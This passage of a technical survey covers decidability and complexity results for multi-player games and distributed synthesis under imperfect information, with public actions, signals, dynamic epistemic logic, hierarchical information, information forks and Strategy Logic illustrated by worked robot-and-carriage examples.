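A public flag for false messages again solves the problem. Each player either announces a share or stays silent, which gives 16 joint actions. Storing the last joint action in the state gives 6 × 17 = 102 states. If both players announce their true shares in the first round, both learn the secret, so neither can gain by switching. Permanent silence is also an equilibrium, because a player learns nothing from its own messages. Both players therefore learn the secret in at least one equilibrium, but not in all of them.

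Honest exchange would no longer be an equilibrium if each player also preferred that the other not learn the secret, because a player who stayed silent would still hear the other's share. The paper omits such preferences for simplicity but notes that the framework can handle them.

### Probabilities, memory limits and other extensions

Later work on related logics often limits memory instead of requiring public actions. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same uniformity rule for shared strategies but allows only memoryless ones. Model checking is PSPACE-complete if the input lists all states. A memoryless strategy is a finite table, so an algorithm can write it down, test it and reuse the space for the next one. If Boolean formulas describe the system compactly, the problem is AEXP(poly)-complete. AEXP(poly)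 is the class of problems solvable in exponential time by a machine that can switch a polynomial number of times between "some choice works" and "all choices work".

Mu, Motamed and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability*, allow random transitions and randomised strategies. Their logic can express the probability that an observer can tell a property is true, given that it is true. Each player has an observation function for joint actions, so public actions are a special case. They show that model checking is in 3EXPSPACE for memoryless strategies, but this does not extend the public-action theorem to randomised strategies with memory.

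The logic of Sierra Miranda and Studer is an alternative to the flag for false messages. It can specify, for example, that player a knows player b's strategy, or that a knows that b knows c's. Model checking is decidable for formulas without common knowledge operators, but the language has no strategy quantifiers, so it cannot express that an equilibrium exists.

*Reasoning about strategies on collapsible pushdown arenas with imperfect information* (2020) proposes extending the public-action result to games with a stack, which have infinitely many states. It describes Strategy Logic on finite public-action games as having elementary complexity, but this is true only of fragments such as ATL* with knowledge.

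## Partly private actions and signals

Many systems come close to having public actions but don't meet the strict condition that every player sees every action. For example, bidders may talk in private before a public auction, and a device on a network may learn how busy the network is but not which other devices are sending. Several weaker conditions also keep verification or synthesis decidable. They allow hidden moves or private facts, but they prevent two teammates from each receiving an endless stream of information that the other cannot work out.

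### Private parts and a shared observation

In the broadcast environments of van der Meyden and Wilke, each player has a private part of the state, which only that player sees and only that player's actions can change. The rest of the state is shared. Any joint action may change the shared part, and all players make the same observation of it, though some of it may be hidden from everyone.

Suppose the robots in the carriage game can no longer see the floor. Both see a lamp that is lit whenever the carriage is at position 0. Each robot has a battery gauge that only it can see, which drops one level when the robot pushes. Actions are then not public, because if the carriage is at position 1 and robot 2 waits, the lamp stays dark whether robot 1 pushes or waits, and robot 2 cannot tell which it did.

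The robots can still coordinate. Once they agree on strategies, robot 1's moves depend only on its gauge and the lamp, and its gauge depends only on the initial level and its own earlier moves. Anyone who knew robot 1's strategy and initial gauge level could work out all its moves by watching the lamp. Van der Meyden and Wilke use this fact to replace the team with a single coordinator who sees only the shared observation. In each round, the coordinator gives each robot an instruction that lists one action for every possible initial gauge level. With three levels and two actions, each robot has 2³ = 8 possible instructions, and the pair has 64.

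Synthesis for a single player is decidable, so it is decidable for broadcast environments. The number of instructions grows exponentially with the number of initial private states. Goals may combine temporal and knowledge operators, with K interpreted under the informed semantics. K_a φ then becomes a statement about what the coordinator would know if it also knew player a's initial private state.

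Uncertainty can grow forever, unlike in a game with public actions. For example, the environment could toss a coin in every round and store the result in the shared part of the state, where no player sees it. This does not threaten decidability, because the tosses leave all players equally ignorant. But if the environment could also drain each robot's battery at will, each robot would keep receiving private information. With a lamp that never changes, this is the case of completely independent components, which Pnueli and Rosner proved undecidable even for goals without knowledge operators.

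Belardinelli and colleagues point out that broadcast environments and games with public actions are different classes, and neither contains the other. The lamp game is a broadcast environment without public actions. Drawing from a shuffled pack can be a public action even if only the player who draws sees the card, but it does not fit into a broadcast environment because the card depends on the order of the pack. In a broadcast environment, a player's private part of the state may depend only on its previous value and the player's own action. The two classes overlap, for example when the shared part of the state is the last joint action and everyone sees it. According to Belardinelli and colleagues, games with public actions can model all the scenarios mentioned in earlier work on broadcast environments.

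### Hidden moves before a fixed round

The 2018 result of Belardinelli and colleagues on bounded private actions allows any kind of hidden move, but only for a limited number of rounds. Every player's state records the explicitly public actions and leaves a blank for the others. A game meets the condition if, for some number b, players use only public actions after round b.

The problem stays decidable because only finitely many histories are possible in b rounds. In the original carriage game, each position has three possible successors. If the first two rounds are private, the three initial positions lead to 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 histories. An algorithm can treat each history as an initial state of a new game, in which players confuse two initial states if they could not tell the two histories apart. All actions in the new game are public, so a player never has to consider more than 27 histories.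 The number of histories grows exponentially with b, so ten private rounds lead to 3¹¹ = 177,147 histories.

The paper's introduction describes the condition as a bounded number of non-public actions in each run, but the definition also limits when these actions can occur. Suppose a player may secretly flip a switch once, at any time. After n rounds, a player who cannot see the switch has to consider n + 1 histories, one for each round in which the flip may have happened and one in which it has not happened. This number grows without bound, so the argument above fails, and the theorem does not cover such games.

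The decidability result holds for an extension of ESL, the logic that combines Strategy Logic with knowledge. The extension adds regular expressions to temporal goals, which can then state, for instance, that p is true in every second round. As with ESL, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. Belardinelli and colleagues suggest applications to collusion and to unreliable channels, where messages may not reach everyone. The definition covers bidders who make secret agreements before an auction, but it covers an unreliable channel only if that channel stops losing messages after some fixed round.

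### Sharing information inside a coalition

*Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* allows private moves throughout the game and restricts only what a coalition learns from outsiders. Each player owns some variables and can choose which other players see their values. If an outsider shows a variable to one member of a fixed coalition A, it must show that variable to every member. Outsiders may still hide variables from the whole coalition, members may keep their own variables private, and players may start with different information.

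This rules out the separate private requests that make the reciting game undecidable. Suppose two histories start in the same state, follow the same joint strategy of A, and are linked by a chain of histories in which some member of A cannot tell each history from the next. The paper proves that no member of A can then tell the two histories apart. In both histories, the members have seen the same things from outside, so they have made the same moves and changed their own variables in the same way. Lasting differences between what the members know can therefore come only from the initial state, as in games with public actions.

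Under the subjective semantics, model checking is decidable for ATL formulas in which every coalition consists of members of A. The paper applies this result to a protocol that checks whether a device is physically close to a reader. It considers an attack known as terrorist fraud, in which the legitimate owner of a distant device helps an accomplice near the reader pass the check. The formula for this attack needs nested strategic operators, as does the one for shifting alliances in Battleships.

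Neither the paper's class of games nor the class of games with public actions contains the other. The paper presents its games as more general because they allow a player to change a variable that nobody else sees, but this only shows that some of its games do not have public actions. Some games with public actions also violate the condition on A. For example, two players from A might take turns drawing cards from the shuffled pack, each seeing only their own cards. Each draw then gives one member of A information that the other lacks, which the condition on A rules out even when all actions are public.

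### Public signals and unseen deviations

*Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (Bouyer, 2017) studies Nash equilibria in games where players do not see each other's actions. After every joint action, all players receive the same signal, which may depend on the joint action and the new state. Each player also remembers its own actions. In a wireless network, for example, all devices could receive the total load as the signal, while each device observes only its own transmission power.

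In an equilibrium, the players know the planned strategies and the initial state, so they can predict the whole play as long as nobody deviates. An algorithm only has to consider deviations by one player at a time, because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone. After a deviation, the players may not know who deviated or the game's current state.

Suppose the carriage is at position 0, the robots cannot see the floor, and the signal only indicates whether the carriage moved. A third player, a guard, has no influence on the carriage in the first round. The plan is for both robots to wait, but the signal shows that the carriage has moved. The guard now has to consider two cases:

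| Who deviated | Position of the carriage | Who knows this for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 pushed | 1 | robots 1 and 2 |
| Robot 2 pushed | 2 | robots 1 and 2 |

The guard must respond the same way in both cases, so its response has to help deter both robots. The robot that kept to the plan knows the other one deviated, so it can choose a punishment suited to that robot.

Bouyer turns the search for an equilibrium into a game with perfect information between two players, Eve and Adam. Each position records, for every player, the set of states the original game might be in if that player has deviated. It also records the planned state if it is still possible that nobody has deviated. Eve proposes a joint action for each case and must give a player the same action in all cases that the player cannot tell apart. Adam chooses the next signal. An equilibrium with given payoffs exists exactly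 when Eve can ensure that the planned play yields these payoffs and no player can get more by deviating. The new game is exponentially larger than the original.

Bouyer uses this game to obtain algorithms for two kinds of payoff. In the first, each player either reaches or misses a goal that an automaton on infinite words can describe. In the second, each player receives a reward in every round, and its payoff is the long-run average of these rewards. In both cases, the sequence of public signals must determine the payoffs.

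If average payoffs may also depend on a player's own private actions, it becomes undecidable whether an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range exists, even for two players. Bouyer proves this using games, already known to be undecidable, in which a player who sees nothing tries to keep the average reward positive. Replacing the public signal with separate private signals also makes the problem undecidable, for three players with simple goals. When two teammates share a goal and their adversary has the opposite one, an equilibrium in which the teammates reach their goal exists exactly when they can force it, because otherwise the adversary could gain by changing its strategy. An algorithm that finds whether such an equilibrium exists would therefore decide whether the teammates can force their goal, which is undecidable.

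### Messages that reveal a whole history

In a full-information protocol, a player who receives a message learns everything the sender has observed, including what the sender learned from others. The players do not control when messages are sent or between whom. *Synthesising Full-Information Protocols* (Berwanger, Doyen and Soullard, 2023) studies this model with a single acting player and n passive observers, where messages may reveal the observers' histories to the player.

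A single message can contain any amount of information. Suppose an observer sees a new bit in every round, and the acting player learns nothing until a message arrives in round 8. That message can reveal any of 2⁸ = 256 sequences of bits. If the next message arrives in round 88, it reveals another 80 bits at once. A tree of everything the player might learn therefore has no limit on the number of branches at a node, but the usual tree automata require one.

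Berwanger, Doyen and Soullard instead construct a finite game with perfect information. Without observers, its positions are the sets of states that the player considers possible. With one observer, the player also has to track what a message might reveal, which is, for each possible state, the set of states that would remain possible if the player learned the observer's history now. There are exponentially many such sets and doubly exponentially many collections of them. Each further observer adds another exponential.

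The synthesis problem is (n+1)-EXPTIME-complete, even if the goal is only to reach a target. The upper bound requires that the player can always observe whatever the goal depends on. With two acting players, the problem is undecidable, because it is already undecidable in the special case where nobody sends a message.

The model helps in designing a process that joins a fixed distributed system, for example to monitor it for faults. The designer does not have to decide in advance what the messages contain. If the process cannot achieve its goal even when every message reveals everything, no other choice of messages will help.

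### From public announcements to arbitrary actions

Dynamic epistemic logic describes a game by an initial situation and a list of possible actions. The situation consists of a finite set of worlds, the facts true in each, and an indistinguishability relation for each player. An action has a precondition, which must be true for the action to take place, and a postcondition, which determines the facts afterwards. Each player also has an indistinguishability relation on actions. After an action, the new worlds are pairs (w, α), where w is an old world that meets the precondition of action α. A player confuses (w, α) with (w′, α′) if it confuses w with w′ and α with α′.

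An action is public if no player confuses it with any other action. A public announcement is a public action that changes no facts. In the muddy children puzzle with three children, the father's announcement that at least one child is muddy can be made only if it is true. This precondition removes the world 000, in which no child is muddy, and leaves the other seven worlds. It serves the same purpose here as the public flag for false statements. A propositional action may be private, but its precondition and postcondition refer only to facts, not to what anyone knows.

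Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2019), in *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, determine how hard it is, in games where players take turns, to find strategies that reach a situation with given facts and knowledge. They name Ramanujam and Simon's 2010 communication-based model, Bouyer's signals, and the games of Belardinelli and colleagues as approaches built on different kinds of public actions. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* extends the 2019 results to goals that combine temporal and knowledge operators. Such a goal could require a team of drones to ensure that, for every zone and at all times, at least one drone knows whether the zone is safe.

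| Actions | One controller who sees everything, reaching a goal | Team whose members have their own views, reaching a goal | The same team, temporal and knowledge goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete for some goals |
| Public actions | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Propositional actions, hierarchical information in the team | decidable | decidable | decidable |
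| Propositional actions | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Arbitrary actions | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Public announcements are the easiest case because they can only remove worlds. With eight worlds, at most seven announcements can remove any, since the actual world always remains. Plays therefore need only polynomially many steps, and an algorithm can explore them one at a time using polynomial memory.

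For the combined goals, the PSPACE result requires a single initial world, players who take turns in a fixed order, and a goal with no X and no temporal operators inside knowledge operators. Under these conditions, players can make each informative announcement as soon as their turn comes, instead of first making uninformative ones. This shortens the play without affecting whether it meets the goal. If the goal contained X, shortening the play could change whether the goal is met, because X makes it depend on the exact number of steps.

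Other public actions can also change facts, so a play may need exponentially many steps, but they never add worlds. With m worlds and p atomic propositions, each world either has disappeared or has one of 2^p combinations of true propositions, so there are at most (2^p + 1)^m situations. For eight worlds and three propositions, this is 9⁸, or about 43 million. An algorithm can search these situations for a way to reach a goal, which takes exponential time. For the combined goals, the 2020 paper constructs a finite game from the situations and applies the algorithm of Belardinelli and colleagues. The whole procedure takes doubly exponential time.

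The 2020 paper also finds a mistake in how the 2019 algorithm for public actions enforces uniformity. The EXPTIME result still holds because uniformity makes no difference in the 2019 games, which have only one actual initial world. Uniformity matters in the 2020 paper because it allows several initial worlds.

With private actions, such as coin tosses that only one player sees, the number of worlds can grow forever. When the actions are propositional, a finite game can still describe all possible plays, because each position only needs to record the last action and the current facts. Finding a strategy with which a controller who sees everything can reach a goal is then in (k+1)-EXPTIME if the goal nests knowledge operators at most k deep. For a team of two, the problem is undecidable, because propositional actions can express the game of Coulombe and Lynch in which each teammate privately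 receives one bit per round. When preconditions may mention knowledge, the problem is undecidable even for a single planner without an opponent.

A team can still use propositional actions if its members can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as the next. Synthesis is then decidable even for the combined goals, if K has the uninformed semantics. The complexity is non-elementary because each team member with a different view of the game adds another exponential.

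## Hierarchical information in games and distributed systems

Public actions limit what players can be unsure about, which rules out games with an unending series of coin tosses that player 1 sees and player 2 does not. Hierarchical information allows such games, and an algorithm can still decide what the two players can jointly guarantee, because player 1 sees everything that player 2 sees.

A team has hierarchical information if one can number its members from 1 to n so that, for all states s and s′ and every i < n,

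if s ∼_i s′, then s ∼_{i+1} s′.

Player 1 is the best informed and player n the worst. Players compare histories state by state, so this ordering also holds for histories. The opponents need no rank, because the team's strategy has to work whatever they do.

Ranking the teammates by what they see changes the outcome of the game with private bits. The teammates' replies had to be equal unless both private bits were 1, and the team could not win. If teammate 1 sees both bits, the team can win every round. Teammate 2 always replies 0, and teammate 1 replies 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Teammate 1 can predict its partner's reply because it knows the agreed strategy and sees everything the reply depends on.

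A ranking also constrains the chains of histories that made the general problem undecidable. If some member of the team cannot tell two histories apart, neither can player n. The two ends of a chain therefore look the same to player n, however long the chain is.

### Removing uncertainty one level at a time

For two teammates, tracking the set K of states that a player considers possible did not work, because player 1 did not know which action to expect from player 2. Player 1 does know this if the players are ranked so that player 1 observes at least as much as player 2. The states in K belong to histories that look the same to player 1. These histories then also look the same to player 2, who must act the same way in all of them. Player 1 can therefore update K from both players' actions and the new observation.

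Reif and Peterson use this to turn a ranked game, in stages, into one with perfect information. Each stage removes the uncertainty of the best-informed players who still have any.

In the carriage game, robot 1 sees the colour of the floor and so cannot tell position 0 from position 2. Suppose robot 2 now sees nothing but can count rounds. The robots want a joint strategy that puts the carriage at position 1 after two rounds, wherever it starts.

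The first stage removes robot 1's uncertainty by replacing the three positions with the sets of positions that robot 1 may have to consider: {0}, {1}, {2} and {0, 2}. Robot 1 always knows the current set, but robot 2 does not. The second stage therefore replaces the sets with collections, each containing every set that might be the current one as far as robot 2 knows. In the resulting game, a single coordinator sees the current collection. It chooses one action for robot 2, and one action for robot 1 for each set in the collection.

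| | Sets in the collection | Robot 2 | Robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | {0, 2} and {1} | waits | pushes in {0, 2}, waits in {1} |
| After one round | {0} and {1} | waits | pushes in {0}, waits in {1} |
| After two rounds | {1} | | |

In the first round, robot 1's push moves the carriage from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 0, and the colour of the floor then shows which. The plan also works if robot 2 pushes in both rounds, provided robot 1 knows this and waits whenever the table prescribes a push, and vice versa.

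After one round, the set {1} covers two histories. The carriage may have started at 0 and moved, or started at 1 and stayed. Robot 1 remembers which of these happened, but the difference no longer matters, so the construction merges them. This merging keeps the new game finite even when the number of histories grows without limit.

The stages have to begin with the best-informed player. If the algorithm began with robot 2, it would get the set {0, 1, 2}, which contains no record of what robot 1 has seen.

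The number of positions grows quickly. The example has 4 possible sets and 15 non-empty collections of them. In general, three positions give up to 7 non-empty sets and 127 non-empty collections of sets. A third player who sees even less than robot 2 would require up to 1.7 × 10³⁸ collections of collections.

Berwanger and colleagues obtain the same nested sets from their infinite perfect-information game, in which each position records a network of histories. They prove that with n ranked players, every such network is equivalent to one of finitely many, and that their number is at most a tower of n exponentials over the number of positions in the original game. Their proof requires that every player can observe whatever the goal depends on. This requirement makes no real difference when the goal is to reach or avoid certain states, as in the example. For other goals, the automata methods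 described below do not need it.

### What each level costs

The running time depends on the number of different views in the team. Players with the same view count as one level, and players who see everything add no level. For k levels, Reif and Peterson's algorithm runs in time at most a tower of k exponentials in the number of positions.

In *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, Peterson, Reif and Azhar (2002) confirm that each additional level adds an exponential. They write k + 1 exponentials because they measure a game's size more compactly, as Reif did for one player. The companion paper, *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, gives matching lower bounds.

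Deciding whether a team with hierarchical information can reach a target is k-EXPTIME-complete for k levels. The case k = 1 is the EXPTIME result for a single player with a partial view. If the number of levels is not fixed, the problem is non-elementary.

Reif and Peterson found a slightly easier class of games, in which the opponents never change anything the team can see. The team therefore learns nothing new from its opponents during play and can fix its moves in advance. For one level, polynomial memory is enough to decide such games.

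### Pipelines

Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, introduced ranked teams to program design. They describe a distributed system by its architecture, which specifies which processes can send signals to which others. In a pipeline, the environment sends signals to process 1, process 1 sends signals to process 2, and so on. Pnueli and Rosner proved that an algorithm can decide whether the processes of a pipeline can be programmed to jointly meet a given temporal specification.

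A pipeline is a ranked team, even though process 2 may send process 3 a bit that process 1 never sees. Process 1 produced everything that process 2 received, so once the programs are fixed, process 1 can work out the bit by simulating process 2.

Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, make this argument precise. They add a feedback link from every process to all earlier ones, which turns the pipeline into a game with hierarchical information. The links do not affect which specifications the system can meet, because each process could already compute what it receives through them.

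### Eliminating processes with automata

Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Synthesizing distributed systems*, extended the result to branching-time specifications, which can require that certain continuations remain possible as well as that every run has some property. Their method covers one-way rings and two-way chains, where neighbours can send each other signals.

Kupferman and Vardi track sets of strategies instead of sets of positions, and they represent these sets by tree automata. For a pipeline, the method works roughly as follows:

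1. Build an automaton that accepts every joint strategy that meets the specification, as if the best-informed process chose the actions of all processes.
2. Eliminate process 1 by letting the automaton guess its actions. The new automaton accepts a strategy for the remaining processes if process 1 has some strategy that completes it.
3. Keep only those strategies for the remaining processes that depend on nothing except what process 2 sees.
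4. Eliminate process 2 in the same way, and continue down the line.

When only the last process is left, the algorithm tests whether the automaton accepts any strategy. If so, it goes back through the processes in reverse order and recovers a program for each.

The order matters for a similar reason as in the game with sets. At each node of the tree, the automaton's guess can depend on everything that led to that node. This is harmless for the best-informed remaining process, which observes all of it, but a guess for any other process could depend on something that process cannot observe.

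The exponential for each level comes from converting the automaton to a nondeterministic one before each elimination, which can make it exponentially larger. The conversion is needed because Step 3 produces an alternating automaton, which may send several copies of itself down the same branch, and these copies could guess different actions for the same process at the same node. A nondeterministic automaton avoids this problem because it sends only one copy down each branch.

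### Information forks

By 2005, researchers had determined separately for pipelines, chains and rings whether synthesis is decidable. Finkbeiner and Schewe replaced these results with a single criterion in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*. An architecture contains an information fork if two processes receive information from the environment, directly or through other processes, and neither can completely deduce what the other has received. Synthesis is decidable for an architecture if and only if it contains no information fork.

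The smallest example has an environment and two processes, p and q, with no link between them. If the environment sends signal a only to p and signal b only to q, there is a fork and the problem is undecidable. If it also sends a to q, then q sees both signals while p sees only a, so there is no fork and the problem is decidable.

Finkbeiner and Schewe show that synthesis is decidable when there is no fork. They rank the processes by what they know about the environment. Process p ranks at least as high as q if every path from the environment to q passes through some channel whose signals p can see in full. Without a fork, any two processes can be compared this way. The algorithm merges processes of equal rank, removes links that carry information from lower to higher ranks, and eliminates the remaining processes from the top down. It takes n-exponential time for n ranks.

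For the other direction, they show that a fork allows the environment to send a separate private stream of information to each of two processes. The specification can then force both processes to output the computation of a Turing machine, as in the undecidable games. This works even if each process has access to the other's output, because the environment gives each one a stream of secret key bits and the specification requires it to encrypt its output with them, so neither output reveals anything to the other process.

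The criterion is sensitive to the size of a ring. Take a two-way ring of five processes in which only process 1 receives signals from the environment, and suppose it sends the same signal to both its neighbours, processes 2 and 5. Process 2 can forward one half of this signal to process 3, and process 5 can forward the other half to process 4, so processes 3 and 4 form a fork. In a ring of four, the neighbours of process 1 still receive the same signal, but only one other process remains, so there is no fork.

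Fixing the program of process 3 also removes the fork from the larger ring. Fixing programs is useful in practice because designers often change only a few components of an otherwise finished system. When an architecture contains forks, one can also search for programs by trying out possible programs for just enough processes to remove all the forks, and letting the algorithm find the rest. The search finds finite-state programs if they exist, but it may never end if they don't. Checking for forks takes time proportional to n² · v for n processes and v variables.

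The criterion applies when specifications may mention every signal in the system. With weaker specifications, synthesis is decidable for more architectures. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard cite a result of Madhusudan and Thiagarajan on specifications that impose a separate condition on each process. Synthesis is then decidable even for pipelines whose last process receives private signals from the environment. Gastin, Sznajder and Zeitoun study specifications that relate only the system's external inputs and outputs. They consider architectures whose channels can carry every input, without delay, to each output process connected to it. For these architectures, synthesis is decidable exactly when one can rank the outputs by how much their processes know about the inputs.

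The condition is stricter for strategic logics. In *Distributed Synthesis for Alternating-Time Logics*, Schewe and Finkbeiner synthesise systems from specifications in ATL* and related logics, where processes may cooperate on some goals and compete on others. They prove that synthesis is decidable if and only if the architecture is hierarchical, which means that of any two processes, one directly receives all the inputs of the other. A pipeline has no fork, but it is not hierarchical. Process 1 can no longer predict what process 2 will send to process 3, because a process's program may now leave several actions open so that a formula can state what the process could achieve by choosing among them.

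### Rankings that use memory, change or lapse

The definition at the start of this section compares what players see at a single moment, and it fixes one ranking for the whole game. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard relax both requirements. In their model, a team plays against nature, which may choose among several next states after each joint action. They compare players by their information sets. A player's information set after a history contains all histories the player cannot distinguish from that one.

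| Ranking | Condition | Goals for which synthesis is decidable | Recognising such games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | one order of the players ranks their information sets after every history | all that an automaton on infinite words can describe | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Changing | after every history, some order ranks the information sets | all that an automaton on infinite words can describe | NLOGSPACE-complete |
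| Recurring | in every play, some order ranks the information sets infinitely often | those that depend only on what all players observe | PSPACE-complete |

NLOGSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve by guessing, using only memory logarithmic in the size of the input. It is contained in PTIME, so an algorithm can recognise the first two kinds of game in polynomial time. Solving the games is non-elementary for all three kinds, since each includes the original ranked games. Whenever the team can win, it can do so with finite-memory strategies.

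**A fixed ranking with memory.** Suppose nature tosses a coin, player 1 sees the result at once, and player 2 sees it one round later, when player 1 sees only a blank screen. In that round, player 2 can tell apart two states that look the same to player 1, so the game does not meet the original definition. But player 1 remembers the result, so player 1 never knows less than player 2.

In every game of this kind, a finite machine can translate the observations of a better-informed player into those of a worse-informed one. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard add the machine's output to what the better-informed player sees. The player learns nothing new from this, and the resulting game meets the original definition.

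To test whether a ranking exists, an algorithm searches for two players who break it. It guesses two histories that the first player cannot tell apart but the second can, and two more for the reverse. It only has to store the current positions of these four histories, so logarithmic memory is enough.

Suppose the robots take turns as lookout. In round 1, robot 1 privately sees a coin toss, and in round 2 both see the result. In round 3, robot 2 privately sees a new toss, and in round 4 both see its result, and so on. No single ranking of the robots by what they know holds throughout the game, but after every round they are either equally informed or one knows more than the other. A distributed system behaves like this if it works in phases, each with its own pipeline, and brings all processes up to date at the end of each phase.

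The proof of decidability introduces shadow players. Shadow 1 acts for whichever player is best informed, shadow 2 for the second best, and so on. The shadows have a fixed ranking, so the earlier result applies to them. Each real player can then follow the strategy of its current shadow, because a player can always work out its own rank. If two histories look the same to a player, they also look the same to every player ranked below it, so the same players rank below it in both.

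A complication arises when two players swap ranks in a single step. The player who moves up learns both what it was missing and something new. The new shadow of the player who moves down receives only that player's latest observation, so it may miss what that player already knew. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard therefore insert an intermediate position where the two players are equally informed.

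The third condition, a recurring ranking, even allows information forks, as long as they do not last. For example, each robot might receive a private bit in every odd round, and both robots might see both bits in every even round. After each odd round, neither robot knows everything the other knows, but one round later they are equally informed again.

The players' information can go unranked for many rounds. In one family of games, nature secretly chooses one of several cycles whose lengths are different prime numbers, and the play moves around it while both players see only zeros. From any position except the last in the cycle, nature may leave and show a 1 to just one of the players, after which the game is effectively over. A player who sees a 0 therefore cannot rule out that the other has just seen a 1, except when the play would be at the last position of its cycle whichever cycle nature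 had chosen. With cycles of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7, the game has 21 positions, and while the play stays on a cycle, the players' information is ranked only once every 210 rounds.

But the intervals always have a maximum length, which is at most exponential in n²v² for n players and v positions. Chains of histories can therefore grow only for a limited time before a ranking returns, and they then reduce to one of the finitely many nested sets of Berwanger, Kaiser and Puchala. The whole game then has a finite version with perfect information. This construction is only correct if all players can observe whatever the goal depends on, which is why goals are restricted. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard conjecture that synthesis is decidable without this restriction.

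The two looser conditions do not make the problem decidable for any more architectures with fixed channels, because a fork in such an architecture already makes it undecidable for some specification. They matter for systems that can redirect messages during a run. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard describe one in which a router blocks any message whose delivery would leave two processes without a ranking, and notifies the sender.

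A team can also preserve a ranking through its own choices. For any finite game, an algorithm can decide whether the team has a winning strategy that keeps the information sets ranked after every history. The algorithm adds a losing state that the play enters as soon as the ranking fails, then solves the resulting game with a changing ranking. If no such strategy exists, the team may still have a winning strategy that does not preserve the ranking. For recurring rankings, it is undecidable whether the team can win while ensuring that a ranking always returns.

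### Rankings in games with probabilities

Rankings also help in models with random events. One such model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), describes a team whose members each have their own view. In general, the standard method plans for all members at once, which can take doubly exponential time at each step. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) shows that if information flows up a hierarchy, an algorithm can find an optimal plan much faster by deciding for one member at a time.

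In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, such as a bidder's valuation of an item, and may not know the types of the others. Jacobovic, Levy and Solan (2026), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, study games whose players can be ordered so that each knows the types of all later players. They prove that an equilibrium exists if payoffs are bounded and each player has finitely many actions, even when there are infinitely many types. Their theorem does not provide a decision procedure.

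## Strategy Logic with hierarchical observations

Strategy Logic can express more complicated questions than synthesis, because a formula can alternate between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies" and can replace a player's strategy in the middle of a play. Berthon and colleagues extend hierarchical information to such formulas. Model checking their logic, SLii (Strategy Logic with imperfect information), is undecidable in general, because it can express distributed synthesis. It becomes decidable if the strategies in inner quantifiers are based on at least as much information as those in the outer ones.

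### Strategies with their own observations

In SLii, each strategy quantifier ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o carries an observation o, which is an equivalence relation on states, and the strategy x must be uniform with respect to o. One observation is finer than another if it distinguishes every pair of states that the other distinguishes. In the carriage game, the coarsest observation is "nothing" and the finest is "full", which reveals the exact position. "Colour" and "texture" lie in between, and neither is finer than the other.

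A player can change what it observes by changing its strategy. Suppose the carriage starts at position 0, and robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor in the first round but has a camera from then on. The formula

⟨⟨x⟩⟩^colour (1, x) A X (¬pos1 ∧ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^full (1, y) A G ¬pos1)

means that robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 under these conditions. It is true, because robot 1 can wait in the first round and then follow the strategy that wins with perfect information. If robot 1 has the camera only in the first round, "full" and "colour" trade places and the formula becomes false, because robot 1 would later have to tell positions 0 and 2 apart by colour.

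SLii also has an operator (a, ?), which releases player a from its strategy, so that a may again take any action. This makes the ATL* formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ easy to translate. The translation quantifies over a strategy for each member of the coalition A with that member's observation, binds the members to these strategies, releases all other players and requires A ψ, where this second A quantifies over plays. Strategies in SLii may also leave several actions open after a history, in which case the quantifier A ranges over all the plays they allow.

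The semantics is objective, so a strategy that a formula introduces partway through a play has to work only from the actual history.

### Hierarchical instances

A hierarchical instance consists of a game and an SLii formula such that whenever a quantifier with observation o₂ lies in the scope of a quantifier with observation o₁, o₂ is at least as fine as o₁ in the game. This condition applies to both existential and universal quantifiers. It depends on the game as well as the formula, because the game determines what each observation reveals. An algorithm can check it in linear time.

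The first camera formula satisfies the condition and the second does not. For a ranked team, one can always satisfy it by starting with the worst-informed member. If robot 2 sees nothing and robot 1 sees colours, the formula

⟨⟨x⟩⟩^nothing ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^colour (2, x)(1, y) A X X pos1

is hierarchical. It would mean the same with the two quantifiers in the opposite order, but it would no longer be hierarchical. Reordering is not always possible. In ⟦x⟧^colour ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^nothing φ, the choice of y may depend on x, so swapping the quantifiers can change the meaning.

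Quantifiers may have incomparable observations if neither is nested inside the other. For example, a formula that starts with ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^nothing may contain ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^colour in one half of a conjunction and ⟨⟨z⟩⟩^texture in the other. The hierarchy condition is harder to meet if players remember their own actions, because one player can then know at least as much as another only if it observes all of the other's actions.

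Krishnendu Chatterjee and Laurent Doyen had already solved several problems with two or three alternating quantifiers, such as ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩^o₁ ⟦x₂⟧^o₂ ⟨⟨x₃⟩⟩^o₃, where player 2 observes at least as much as player 1 and player 3 observes everything. According to Berthon and colleagues, all of these are hierarchical instances except the one in which the first player has perfect information.

### Security clearances and lost sensors

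Consider a system with two security levels, where level 2 gives access to more data than level 1. Let o₁ and o₂ be the corresponding observations, and let level₁ and level₂ mean that agent a has the respective clearance. The formula

goal ∨ (level₁ ∧ ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o₁ (a, x) A F (goal ∨ (level₂ ∧ ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o₂ (a, x) A F goal)))

means that a can reach its goal, if necessary by first obtaining the higher clearance and then using the additional data. Since o₂ is finer than o₁, the formula is hierarchical. It extends to any number of levels in the same way.

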